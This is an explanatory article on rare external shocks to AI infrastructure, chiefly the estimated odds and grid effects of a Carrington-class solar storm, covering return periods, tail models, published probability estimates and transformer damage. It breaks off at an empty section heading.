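# Rare external shocks in planning for AI systems: how likely they are, why designers neglect them and how to plan for them

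## What a wild card is and what AI systems depend on

A wild card is an event that someone could name in advance and that planners judge unlikely, but that would have a large effect if it happened. The term comes from futures studies, a field that describes possible futures so that governments and companies can test their plans against them. A severe solar storm is a wild card for anyone who runs electrical equipment. For an AI system, the wild cards of most interest are external shocks, which start outside the system and its operator's control and disrupt something the system depends on, such as electricity. A bug in the operator's code is not an external shock, even if it does a lot of damage.

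### Wild cards and black swans

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, a Danish think tank, introduced the idea of wild cards in 1992 with the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation. Their joint publication, *Wild Cards: A Multinational Perspective*, applied the term to future events that are relatively improbable but likely to have a high impact. The Copenhagen institute's *Using the Future* (2025) dates its own work with the method to 1990 at the latest. John Petersen, an American futurist who founded the Arlington Institute, brought the term to a wider public in the late 1990s with his book *Out of the Blue*.

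Petersen's *Wild Cards* (2001), an article adapted from the book, requires that a wild card be global in scope, potentially disruptive for good or ill, beyond the control of any single institution, and fast. The loss of one company's data centres would not qualify. The article does name one event relevant to AI systems, a failure of the internet caused by a virulent worm or a deliberate attack.

Later writers loosened nearly all of these conditions. Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, a review from the research arm of the US Forest Service, collects definitions under which a wild card may be local or global and may unfold quickly or slowly. Even "low probability" is disputed. The futurist Elina Hiltunen, whom Bengston cites, defines wild cards as momentous events that unfold rapidly but need not be improbable. Pandemics are hard to classify as improbable, since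 epidemiologists had warned for years before 2020 that one would come and only the date was unknown. It seems sensible to read "low probability" as unlikely within the period a plan covers, however likely the event is over a century.

The better-known term is black swan, from the essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, Taleb gives such an event three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable. The first attribute separates black swans from wild cards in practice, because a planner can list a wild card, estimate its chance and test a design against it, but cannot do this for an event nobody has imagined.

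Not all writers use these terms this way. Bengston sorts wild cards by how easily experts could detect them beforehand, and counts black swans as the undetectable kind. The risk researcher Terje Aven, in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015), instead counts as black swans some events that most futurists would call wild cards, namely those that analysts have thought of but judged too improbable to occur. He also includes "unknown knowns", where one group lacks knowledge that another group has. These matter for AI systems because the people who design the systems are rarely specialists in geomagnetism or submarine cables. Taleb likewise argues that a black swan depends on the observer, and gives the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Similarly, a solar storm that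 shuts down a data centre could be a black swan to the engineer who runs it and a wild card to a geophysicist, and the engineer can often address this by consulting the geophysicist.

In statistics, tail risk is the risk from rare, extreme outcomes, those at the far end of a probability distribution. If most power cuts at a site last minutes but one in a thousand lasts weeks, the tail risk is the risk from the long ones. It can exceed the risk from all the others combined, especially when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extremes are more frequent than a bell curve would predict. In engineering, common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. For example, a single delivery of contaminated fuel can stop two diesel generators that seemed independent. Shared causes like this are the main reason backups fail together.

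### The layers beneath an AI system

An AI model depends on layers of equipment and supply lines that its users don't see. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes them as an industrial plant, with sites that draw tens to hundreds of megawatts of power and also need cooling, water and optical links. The table lists the layers from the inside out, with one outside event that could disable each.

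| Layer | What it is | An outside event that could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | An accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models | A high-energy particle from space flips a bit in memory and crashes the computation |
| Cluster | Many accelerators, often thousands, on a fast network and working on one job | A brief dip in the supply voltage resets enough machines to stop the job |
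| Data centre | The building, with its power equipment, cooling and controls | An intruder feeds false readings to the cooling controls and forces a shutdown |
| Availability zone | One or more data centres within a cloud region, which the provider builds to fail independently of the region's other zones | A flood reaches the zone's buildings |
| Cloud region | A group of zones in one geographical area, which customers choose as a location for their computing | A major earthquake strikes the whole area |
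| Power grid | The power stations, lines and transformers that supply the region | A solar storm drives currents through the transformers |
| Network cables | The optical fibres, on land and under the sea, that link data centres to users and to one another | An undersea landslide breaks several cables on one route |
| Chip supply | The factories and suppliers that provide new and replacement chips | A blockade of Taiwan halts exports of advanced chips |

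The events in the upper rows are small, and some are routine. Stray particles flip bits in large computer systems all the time, and engineers design for it. Events in lower rows are generally rarer, and they affect more of the system because each layer serves many units of the layer inside it. A grid failure can reach every zone of a region at once, even zones that the provider placed in separate buildings so that they would not fail together.

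The layers also differ in how quickly a failure causes harm. Batteries and diesel generators can keep a data centre running through a short power cut, so the grid becomes the critical layer only when the outage outlasts the fuel or damages the equipment between the grid and the computers. Losing the chip supply causes harm over months, because existing systems keep running but the operator can't replace failed chips or expand. The effect of a failure also depends on what the system is doing. Training a large model requires tightly coordinated computation across a dense cluster, so losing one part can halt the whole run until engineers restart it from the last saved state. Answering users' requests, known as inference, can move to another region if the operator keeps a copy of the model and spare capacity there.

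Data centres depend on the grid, and the grid's stability also depends on them. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026), a study of how new plants and loads connect to American grids, reports incidents between 2024 and 2025 in which more than a gigawatt of data-centre load disconnected within seconds. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. When that much demand disappears, the generators still running produce too much power, and operators must rebalance the grid before voltage and frequency drift out of range. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert on large loads in September 2025 and raised it in May 2026 to Level 3, only the third alert at that level in its 58-year history. Some facilities cannot stay connected during a brief fault on the line, so a fault that begins outside a data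 centre can grow into a larger disturbance that affects the data centre in turn. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, concludes that demand from such facilities increases the risk to grid stability.

The location of data centers adds to the exposure. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific will together hold more than 90% of computing capacity for AI. These regions are too large for a single storm or earthquake to cover, so the study's local results are more informative. In Oregon, Virginia and Ireland, its index of stress on the power system may exceed 0.25, the level it uses as a sign of a vulnerable grid. More diversified systems, such as those of Texas and Japan, absorb the new load more easily. The index measures strain from rising demand, not exposure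 to shocks, but a grid with little slack has less room to recover from a shock.

Concentration among suppliers has a similar effect, wherever their customers are located. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which examines British rules for keeping financial services running through disruption, notes that a few firms supply the leading models and that the infrastructure under those firms is even more concentrated. It is reasonable for a bank to buy from the most reliable provider, but if most banks do so, one outage affects all of them at once, which is a common-cause failure across the industry. No bank can tell from its own records how many others share its provider.

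### Return periods and the sum of small chances

Engineers usually express the rarity of a hazard as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A flood of at least the size of a 100-year flood happens once every 100 years on average, so the chance of one is about 1% in every year, including the year after the last one. The phrase misleads many people because it suggests that these floods come on a schedule.

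The chance over a longer span takes three short steps. If the return period is T years, the chance of an event in one year is 1/T, so the chance of a year without one is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, the chance of n years in a row without an event is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

The chance of a 100-year event happening at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Over a century the chance is about 63%, so a hundred years may well pass without the event.

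Solar storms show both how these figures can be used and how uncertain they are. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) reports a talk by Jeffrey Love, an adviser on geomagnetic research at the US Geological Survey. He cited estimates that a storm like that of March 1989, which collapsed the Hydro-Québec power system in Canada, recurs about every 44 years. By the formula, that is a chance of about 20% in any ten years. The storms of 1859 and 1921 were larger, and the statistics rate each as a 500-year event, which would mean about 2% in ten years. Love himself pointed out the difficulty that two such storms arrived within 62 years. A 500-year event has a nearly 12% chance of recurring in that time, so the two storms do not refute the estimate, but they are a reason to treat it as uncertain.

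Small chances add up when an AI system faces many hazards. If ten separate hazards each have a return period of 100 years, the chance that none occurs in a given year is 0.99^10. Over five years it is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, which leaves about a 39.5% chance of at least one event. A planner who looks at the hazards one at a time sees a chance of under 5% for each over the same five years and may dismiss them all. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies similarly argues that some wild card is very likely in every decade, even though any given one is unlikely within ten years.

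This is the basic case for attending to events that each look negligible, and it holds only if the hazards are real, severe and independent. If the true return periods are 1,000 years, the chance of at least one event in five years falls from 39.5% to 4.9%. If five of the ten hazards would cause only a short outage that generators can bridge, the chance of a severe event is about 22%. If all ten events had one underlying cause and always struck together, the chance of trouble in five years would also be 4.9%, but all ten would happen at once. Correlation makes bad years fewer and much worse, which is a problem for an operator whose backups can cope with only one failure at a time.

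Bengston claims that long-term planning rarely accounts for wild cards and usually assumes that present trends will continue. His examples are forecasts for American forests, so they make it plausible that designers of AI systems also neglect wild cards, but they don't establish it.

The second question is whether neglect is always a mistake. An operator who expects to replace its chips after five years has only about a 1% chance of facing a 500-year storm in that time, and protection costs money every year. Someone else may also be better able to act. Love told the workshop that the power industry takes magnetic storms seriously, and that grid operators often add generating capacity and prepare to reroute electricity when a storm may be coming. A data-centre designer who leaves solar storms to the grid operator may be careless or may be sensibly relying on people who know more about the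 problem.

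## How the chance of a rare event is estimated

Jeffrey Love quoted a 500-year return period for storms like that of 1859, which amounts to a chance of about 2% in ten years. Other researchers' published estimates for such a storm range from 0.33% to 12%, even though most of them used the same measurements. Those measurements include no storm that large, so each researcher had to extrapolate, and there are several defensible ways to do that.

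### The record, and the storm outside it

The sun sometimes throws off a cloud of magnetised gas called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits Earth, it can cause a geomagnetic storm, in which a ring of electric current around the planet strengthens and weakens the magnetic field at the ground. The storm-time disturbance index, or Dst, measures this weakening in nanotesla (nT). *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm* (Love and colleagues, 2024) describes how the index is calculated. Four low-latitude observatories, in South Africa, Japan, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, measure the horizontal part of the field. Analysts subtract each site's normal level and ordinary daily variation, adjust for latitude, and average the four results for each hour. The index is negative during a storm, but many writers drop the minus sign, so a bigger number means a stronger storm.

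On a quiet day the geomagnetic index stays within about 20 nT of zero. Researchers often call a storm of 250 nT or more a super-storm. *Web application for retrospective geomagnetic storm detection, main phase analysis* (2026) counts 27 of these between 1964 and May 2026, slightly more than four a decade. *A Pileup of Coronal Mass Ejections Produced the Largest Geomagnetic Storm* (2024) puts the storm of May 2024, the strongest in two decades, at 412 nT. The largest storm since the continuous record began in 1957 was that of March 1989, at 589 nT.

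The storm of 1859, known as the Carrington event, came a century before the index. Most of the probability estimates put it at 850 nT, 44% above the largest storm in the index. That figure is a reconstruction from the records of one observatory, at Colaba in Bombay, where staff read the instruments by eye. Love and colleagues reworked the Colaba readings and got a middle estimate of 964 nT, with a 68% chance that the true value lay between 855 and 1,087. Leaving out the most extreme reading lowered the estimate to 866 nT, with a range of 768 to 977. They had reason to doubt that reading, because in their model only about one in a million storms of this size would disturb one site so strongly. An older estimate of 1,760 nT came from treating the lowest momentary reading as an hourly average.

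Dst is also an imperfect measure of a storm's danger. Roodman (2015), in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, a review for the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that power lines respond to changes over seconds or minutes, often at high latitudes, while Dst averages measurements taken near the equator over whole hours. Researchers use it because its record goes back further than those of better measures. Estimates of how often an 850 nT storm occurs don't measure how much damage it would do.

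### Thin tails and fat tails

To extrapolate, a statistician chooses a family of curves for the chance that a storm exceeds a given strength x, fits it to the observed storms, and reads off the value at 850 nT. Most studies in this literature use one of three families. The curve starts at strength u.

An exponential tail is thin and has the formula P(X > x) = e^(−(x − u)/σ). Every additional σ nanotesla divides the chance by about 2.7, however strong the storm already is.

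Under a power law, the chance of an event stronger than x is P(X > x) = (u/x)^a, so it falls by the same factor each time x doubles. Each doubling is a larger increase than the last, so the curve falls more and more slowly, a pattern called a fat tail.

A lognormal distribution lies between the two. The logarithm of the storm's strength follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread s, so P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Lognormal distributions tend to arise when many random factors multiply together.

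Roodman drew a power-law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution and compared their chances of exceeding a value of 10, in arbitrary units. The chance was 10% for the power law, 1% for the lognormal and 0.01% for the exponential, although the power-law and exponential curves looked much alike on an ordinary graph.

The same thing happens with storms. Suppose that one in ten storms above 250 nT also exceeds 500 nT, and that an exponential and a power law both match that fraction exactly. Of the storms above 250 nT, one in 250 would exceed 850 nT under the exponential and one in 58 under the power law. The power law's estimate is about four times higher at 850 nT and about 1,000 times higher at 1,700 nT. Data below 500 nT can show which is right only if there are enough of them to reveal how the curve bends, and the strongest storms, which would show this best, are the rarest.

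Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, offers a way to avoid choosing a family by taste. The familiar bell curve emerges when one averages many observations, almost regardless of what they are. Something similar holds for extremes. Beyond a high enough threshold, nearly every distribution comes close to a member of one family, the generalized Pareto distribution:

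P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the tail falls at first, and the shape ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how it falls later. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential. A positive ξ gives a fat tail that eventually behaves like a power law. A negative ξ means storms have a maximum possible strength, at u − σ/ξ. The statistician estimates ξ from the data instead of deciding on it beforehand.

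The estimated chance depends heavily on the shape parameter, ξ. With a threshold of 150 nT and a scale of 70 nT, close to the values in Roodman's fit, 850 nT lies exactly ten scale units above the threshold. Roodman counted 134 storms above 150 nT between 1957 and September 2014, about 23 a decade. The table shows how small changes in ξ affect the estimate.

| Shape ξ | Share of storms above 150 nT that also exceed 850 nT | Chance of at least one in a decade |
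|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% |
| 0 (exponential) | 1 in 22,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 240 | 9% |

In a real fit, the parameters could not be varied this freely, because the data constrain scale and shape together. A fatter tail would usually come with a smaller scale. Still, the last three rows cover most of the range of published estimates.

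A physical ceiling could in principle narrow the choice. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) assumes a maximum of 2,500 nT in one of its models. A study in *Nature* in July 2026 gives some reason for caution about assuming a low ceiling. According to Al Jazeera's *دراسة تكشف أن العواصف الشمسية أخطر مما كان يُعتقد*, earlier researchers had seen Earth's response level off as the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the sun, grew stronger. They had mostly measured the wind 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. When the new team used more than a million measurements from spacecraft close to Earth, the levelling off disappeared. The study concerns currents in the upper atmosphere, not Dst, so it doesn't refute Love's figure.

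### Estimates for the next ten years

In 2012, Pete Riley of Predictive Science, a company in San Diego, published the best-known estimate of the chance that a geomagnetic storm as strong as the one in 1859 will occur within a decade. His 2014 presentation to a committee of the National Academies, *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events*, lists the assumptions: storms arrive independently of one another, their average rate stays roughly constant, and their strengths follow a power law at least up to the size of the 1859 storm. Riley fitted the power law to storms above 100 nT and used it to estimate the share p that would exceed 850 nT, the threshold for a storm like that of 1859. If an average decade has N storms above 100 nT, the chance that at least one exceeds 850 nT is 1 − e^(−Np), which Riley calculated to be 12%. There are about 65 storms above 100 nT in a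 decade, so 12% implies that roughly one in 500 of them would match the 1859 storm.

Riley's other estimate of 12%, from the speeds of coronal mass ejections, is weaker independent support than it seems. His first fit to the speeds implied an 85% chance per decade, which he rejected as not credible. He then got 12% by refitting the power law to ejections faster than 2,000 kilometres a second. The mathematician Stephen Parrott found in *Analysis of "On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events"* (2014) that the second fit relied on only about 20 of the 14,735 ejections.

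Roodman mainly objects to the power law. In each of Riley's graphs, the most extreme events fall below the fitted line, as they would if the true curve bent downwards and the line overstated the risk. Roodman fitted both a power law and a generalized Pareto curve to the Dst record. The power law gave a chance of 17.6% per decade, more than fifty times the 0.33% from the generalized Pareto, which fitted the strongest storms more closely.

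Riley later tested the assumption himself. In *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, Riley and Love (2017) estimate the chance at 10.3% with a power law and 3.0% with a lognormal distribution. They warn that the results depend crucially on the statistical model, the definition of an extreme event, the fitting technique and the data. They add that the figures may be upper limits if the sun is entering a quieter period.

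Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, questioned a different assumption, that storms arrive at a constant rate. They studied the waiting times between storms from 1957 to 2017 and found that strong storms cluster. In their model, the chance of a storm is highest just after the last one and then declines. The chance of another 1859-size storm is 3.33% in the decade after 1859 and 0.92% in the decade from 2018. They also tested the tail directly, firmly rejecting a power law but finding the data compatible with an exponential.

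In *Using the aa Index Over the Last 14 Solar Cycles*, Chapman, Horne and Watkins (2020) got a longer record from the aa index, which combines readings from two observatories on opposite sides of the world and goes back to 1868. Its scale is too coarse to measure individual extremes, so they averaged the top 0.5% of readings in each year. For the years since 1957, this average tracked the year's strongest Dst value fairly well, and they used the relationship to estimate a yearly Dst extreme for all 150 years to 2017. They put the chance of an 1859-size storm at 0.7% per year, or about 7% over ten years. That is ten times the 0.70% per decade that Roodman estimated in 2017.

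| Estimate | Tail | Chance per decade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, as published in 2012 | Power law | 12% | None given |
| Riley and Love | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% |
| Riley and Love | Lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% |
| Moriña and colleagues | Exponential | 0.92% | 0.46–1.88% |
| Roodman, 2015 | Generalized Pareto | 0.33% | 0–4.0% |
| Roodman, revised 2017 | Generalized Pareto | 0.70% | 0–11.6% |
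| Chapman and colleagues | Exponential | About 7% | None given for this size |

Chapman and colleagues also found an exponential tail, yet their estimate is more than seven times that of Moriña and colleagues, so fat versus thin tails can't explain the whole disagreement. Their tail falls more slowly. In their fit, a storm ten times rarer is about 340 nT stronger, compared with about 190 nT in the other. The longer record includes years such as 1921 and 1938, which they rank as the two most active of the 150, and the record since 1957 has no comparable years. However, their conversion from one index to the other is rough. It ranks 2003 above 1989, although the Dst observatories measured their strongest storm in 1989.

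### What older storms add

Historical reconstructions give the best reason to distrust the lowest estimates. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) groups three storms as comparable in strength. It cites about 949 nT for 1859 and 907 ± 132 nT for 1921, and conservatively estimates at least 834 nT for 1872. If all three count, two more storms of the 1859 class have occurred in the 167 years since. At a rate of 0.70% per decade, the probability of that would be about 0.6%. The calculation by Moriña and colleagues also assumes that no such storm has occurred since 1859, which these reconstructions contradict.

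A crude estimate from the two later storms is one every 84 years or so, about 11% per decade. The count starts in 1859 but excludes that year's storm. This avoids an error that Roodman noticed in a similar calculation by Love, who began his count with the event that had drawn attention to the subject. But two events are a tiny sample, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 35% per decade. The reconstructions are also uncertain. The 1872 value of 834 nT rests on one station and is slightly below the usual threshold of 850 nT. If neither later storm reached that threshold, there is no conflict with the low estimates.

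Love's 2021 paper used storms from 1902 to 2016, which include the 1921 storm but not the two earlier ones. He estimated the once-a-century storm at 663 nT, with a 68% interval of 497 to 694 nT. By that estimate, an 850 nT storm would be rarer than once a century. Three models fit his data about equally well, and his once-a-century figure came from the one that gave the lowest chances of a super-storm.

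Spacecraft have also recorded large ejections that missed Earth. The same paper on the 2024 storm describes one in July 2012 as Carrington-class and another in July 2017 as a possible rival to the 1989 storm. These show that the sun still produces such ejections, but they don't by themselves raise the estimates, because a record of storms on Earth already reflects how often ejections miss.

Recent work has mostly addressed storms of a different size from the 1859 storm. *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm* (Elvidge and Themens, 2025) estimates that a storm as strong as the one in May 2024 occurs about once every 12.5 years, and one that lasts as long occurs once every 41 years. For a storm of the 1859 class, a January 2026 report from the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council gives a return period of about 100 to 200 years, according to *Вчені попереджають*, a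 news report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. That would mean a 5% to 10% chance per decade.

Tree rings provide another new line of evidence. High-energy particles from the sun create radioactive carbon in the atmosphere, which trees absorb, so a violent solar event can leave a jump in radioactive carbon in a single ring. The Insider's *Солнечные бури, каких не видела современная цивилизация*, a Russian news report, describes a study of European oaks that found four such jumps, around the years 14, 553, 675 and 954. It says that storms several times stronger than that of 1859 occur about once every 200 years. Pujol (2026), in *Une tempête solaire 10 fois plus puissante*, a French report on the same study, says only that the four jumps could correspond to events of intermediate size. Pujol's cautious wording is better because carbon measures particles, not the ejections that cause magnetic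 storms. Roodman raised the same doubt in 2015 about two much larger jumps, from 774 and 993, because nobody knew whether the magnetic disturbances had been proportionally large.

A few per cent per decade seems the most reasonable estimate of the chance of such a storm, though 1% and 12% are both still plausible. The low estimates come from careful statistics on a short record, and the higher ones depend on either a doubtful power law or old storms whose strength is uncertain. For an operator whose chips last five years, the chance of such a storm in that time is between roughly 0.5% and 6%.

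### What happened to the 12%

Riley attached many caveats to his estimate, but most readers never saw them. In a post on the website of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, Roodman quotes the *Wired* headline "1 in 8 Chance of Catastrophic Solar Megastorm by 2020". The headline presented the chance of a storm as the chance of a catastrophe, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires estimating the storm's effects.

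Parrott criticised NASA as well as the press. An article on the agency's website quoted Riley as saying that the statistics appeared to be correct. Parrott thought the article left the impression that any statistician would reach 12% from the same data. This mattered to him because a chance that high could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on protection. He also found that some of Riley's published numbers did not follow from the stated method. However, Parrott had to guess at steps that Riley's paper left unclear, and in January 2015 he added a notice that new evidence had changed most of his probability figures. His argument against assuming a power law without examining it does not depend on those figures.

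### When a 95% interval is too narrow

Several of the estimates come with a 95% confidence interval. If a researcher used the same method on many sets of data, 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true value. Roodman tested whether the standard methods achieve that rate for extremes and described his tests in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* (2017).

He generated millions of artificial data sets for which he knew the true size of the once-a-century storm. He then applied eight methods to each and checked how often their intervals contained that size. Most of the supposed 95% intervals did so only 85% to 90% of the time, so they missed two or three times as often as they should have.

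Many methods assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is true only of large samples. Roodman illustrates this with an unfair coin that comes up heads 1% of the time. After 100 tosses, the distribution of the number of heads is still lopsided, bunched near zero with a long tail to the right. It takes around 1,000 tosses for the distribution to look symmetrical. Data on extreme storms resemble the 100-toss case, with few events and a long tail on the dangerous side, so a symmetrical margin of error leaves out possibilities that deserve attention.

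One of the older methods, the likelihood ratio test, performed best. It finds the values of the unknown quantity that would make the observed data reasonably probable, and it does not need the bell curve. Applied to the real Dst record, it widened the interval for an 1859-size storm from 0–4.0% to 0–11.6% per decade. A separate correction for small samples raised the central estimate from 0.33% to 0.70%. The top of the new interval is just below Riley's 12%, so the analysis that most strongly disputed his figure could not exclude values close to it.

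Even a reliable interval covers only the uncertainty within its model. Roodman's simulations drew data from distributions of known form, but data from the real sun may not follow those distributions. Moriña and colleagues give a range of 0.46% to 1.88%, which is narrow because they assume their waiting-time model is correct. The range includes Roodman's revised estimate of 0.70%, but not the 3.0% that Riley and Love got from a lognormal distribution or the 7% from Chapman and colleagues.

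### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this last problem into a general argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main case was the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had a negligible chance of destroying the Earth. An analysis that reports a tiny risk, they argued, really reports the risk on the condition that the analysis is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the analysis A. The full probability is then

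P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

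The formula is a basic rule of probability, so only the numbers put into it can be disputed. The chance of error is the easier number to defend. An analysis can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in its arithmetic, and the storm literature has examples of each. Riley used nitrate in ice cores as one of his records of solar storms, but Roodman reports that later work firmly rebutted the link between nitrate and storms. The power law is a doubtful model. Roodman's 2015 review has inconsistent arithmetic. It gives 0.33% in one place and 0.266% in another for the same quantity, and the parameters in one of its footnotes imply about 0.8%. In this field, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw would be a very optimistic estimate.

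The last number, P(X|not A), is harder to estimate. A flawed analysis can still have a true conclusion, and finding a mistake in a safety calculation does not make the disaster likely. P(X|not A) is therefore whatever probability one would have given the disaster without the analysis. If that is also one in a billion, the total does not change. If it is one in a million, the total only doubles. For the collider, a sceptic can say that 1 in 1,000 was an arbitrary choice, and that the answer of one in a million simply repeats that assumption. A defender can reply that nobody may claim one in a billion without showing that the second term is smaller still. Both are right, so the argument works better for testing very confident claims than for producing estimates.

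For storms, the fallback estimate can come from the count of historical storms, which does not depend on any tail model. Suppose a planner gives an 80% chance that Roodman's analysis is sound, and otherwise uses the crude 11% from the count. The result is 0.8 × 0.70% + 0.2 × 11%, or about 2.8% per decade. That is about four times Roodman's figure, and most of it comes from the fallback. The same method can also lower an estimate. A planner who gives even odds to Riley's 12% and Roodman's 0.70% ends up at about 6%, half of Riley's figure.

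The effect is much larger for smaller probabilities. Moriña and colleagues calculate a 0.0005% chance per decade of a storm of 1,760 nT, while Riley's power law gives 1.5% for one of 1,700 nT. If the power law has a 5% chance of being right, the combined estimate is about 0.075%, roughly 150 times the lower estimate.

Engineers meet the same problem when they multiply the failure rates of backups. If three power supplies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion. But there may also be a 1 in 1,000 chance that they share a hidden weakness, so that whatever stops one stops all three. In that case, the chance of losing all three is the failure rate of a single supply, 1 in 1,000, which the engineer already knows. This makes the overall chance of losing all three about one in a million.

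## What a severe solar storm would do to power, cables and chips

A storm like that of 1859 could disrupt an AI system by cutting off its electricity, disturbing the undersea cables that connect it to distant users, or exposing its chips to particle radiation. Losing electricity is by far the most serious of these, and researchers disagree about it most. Their estimates of how long a blackout would last range from hours to a year or two, and much of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about damaged transformers.

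### From the sun to the transformer

The cloud from a coronal mass ejection takes from less than a day to several days to reach Earth. It strengthens electric currents high in the atmosphere, which makes the magnetic field at the ground fluctuate. The changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the ground across whole regions. The speed of the change matters more than its size, so engineers usually measure the danger in nanotesla per minute.

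*Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) describes a reasonable worst case on behalf of a group of British experts. In this scenario, the magnetic field changes by 5,000 nT in a minute, compared with a British record of 1,100 nT, measured in Scotland in March 1989. The electric field in the ground exceeds 20 volts per kilometre in places. The largest spike lasts one to five minutes, and smaller ones recur for hours or days. Such intense disturbances seem to extend a few hundred kilometres at most, enough to cover much of the UK but only a small part of the United States.

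A field of 20 volts per kilometre would add up to about 4,000 volts along a typical 200 km power line in Maine, the geophysicist Anna Kelbert told Enlit, an energy-industry outlet. Transmission lines have very little resistance, so this voltage can drive a large current, called a geomagnetically induced current, along the line, through the earthed transformers at its ends and back through the ground. In a storm like that of 1859, Hapgood and colleagues expect tens to hundreds of amps at a substation. The servers in a data centre are safe from this particular effect because their wiring is short. Across a building 500 metres long, the same field amounts to 10 volts.

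A transformer works by magnetising an iron core in alternate directions, 50 or 60 times a second. The storm's current changes so slowly that it in effect magnetises the core steadily in one direction. During half of every cycle, this adds to the normal magnetisation and the core reaches its magnetic limit, a condition called half-cycle saturation. Magnetic flux then leaks out of the core and heats the windings and the metal around them. The transformer also draws far more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields without doing useful work, and if the grid runs short of it, the voltage sags. Saturation also distorts the alternating current, which can cause protective relays to disconnect equipment that has no fault.

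These effects can end in a voltage collapse, in which sagging voltage and tripping relays quickly bring down a whole region's grid. Most of the equipment survives, and operators can often restart the grid within hours. Overheating is more local, but recovery takes much longer because the heat ruins individual transformers. Hapgood and colleagues say that replacing one takes one to two months if there is a spare elsewhere in the UK, and much longer if someone has to order a new one. Britain's system operator now keeps more spares for this reason. For the United States, *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 government estimate of 5 to 16 months for a new transformer, with longer waits when demand is high.

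The strength of the electric field at the surface depends heavily on local geology, and it is greater where the rock conducts electricity poorly. Love, Sobieszczyk and colleagues (2024), in *The Solar Cycle, Geology, and Geoelectric Hazards for Power Grids*, find the highest American hazard in the Upper Midwest and the East, where such rock is common. According to research that Verma and colleagues cite, one site in Virginia had the highest 100-year field of any site studied across the Northeast, and another site in the state had the lowest.

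### Quebec in 1989 and the storm of May 2024

The storm of March 1989 brought down the Hydro-Québec grid by triggering its protective systems. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) counts seven failures within 57 seconds, and the whole grid was down in about 90 seconds. More than six million people lost power for about nine hours. The lasting damage was small. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, report $6.5 million of direct damage to equipment and $13.2 million for all repairs. Overheating is also a danger, and a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed in the same storm.

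Scientists have since calculated that the field at one site in Maine reached 22.79 volts per kilometre during that storm, above the level in the British worst case. Yet the blackout was in Canada. For the United States, *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (Love, Bedrosian and colleagues, 2026) describes only interference with power systems, mostly where the ground resists current. A very strong field at one place is therefore not enough to predict a blackout, which also depends on the direction of the lines, the length of the spike and the design of the grid.

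The May 2024 storm reached about 70% of the 1989 storm's strength on the Dst index. Hapgood and colleagues report no damaging effects on Great Britain's grid. New Zealand's grid operator followed a research-based plan and disconnected selected lines during the storm. Both measurements and modelling suggest that this reduced the currents in its transformers. Verma and colleagues also cite a survey in which infrastructure operators reported 149 protective actions prompted by the storm.

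This is some evidence that operators have learned from 1989, but it doesn't show how they would handle a storm twice as strong. Jeffrey Love had told the National Academies workshop that the power industry takes magnetic storms seriously, but in a statement from USGS (2025), the US Geological Survey, he said an intense storm could be far more hazardous than the industry is prepared for. Both remarks could be true if the industry has prepared seriously, but for a weaker storm than it should have.

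### Why the damage estimates differ so much

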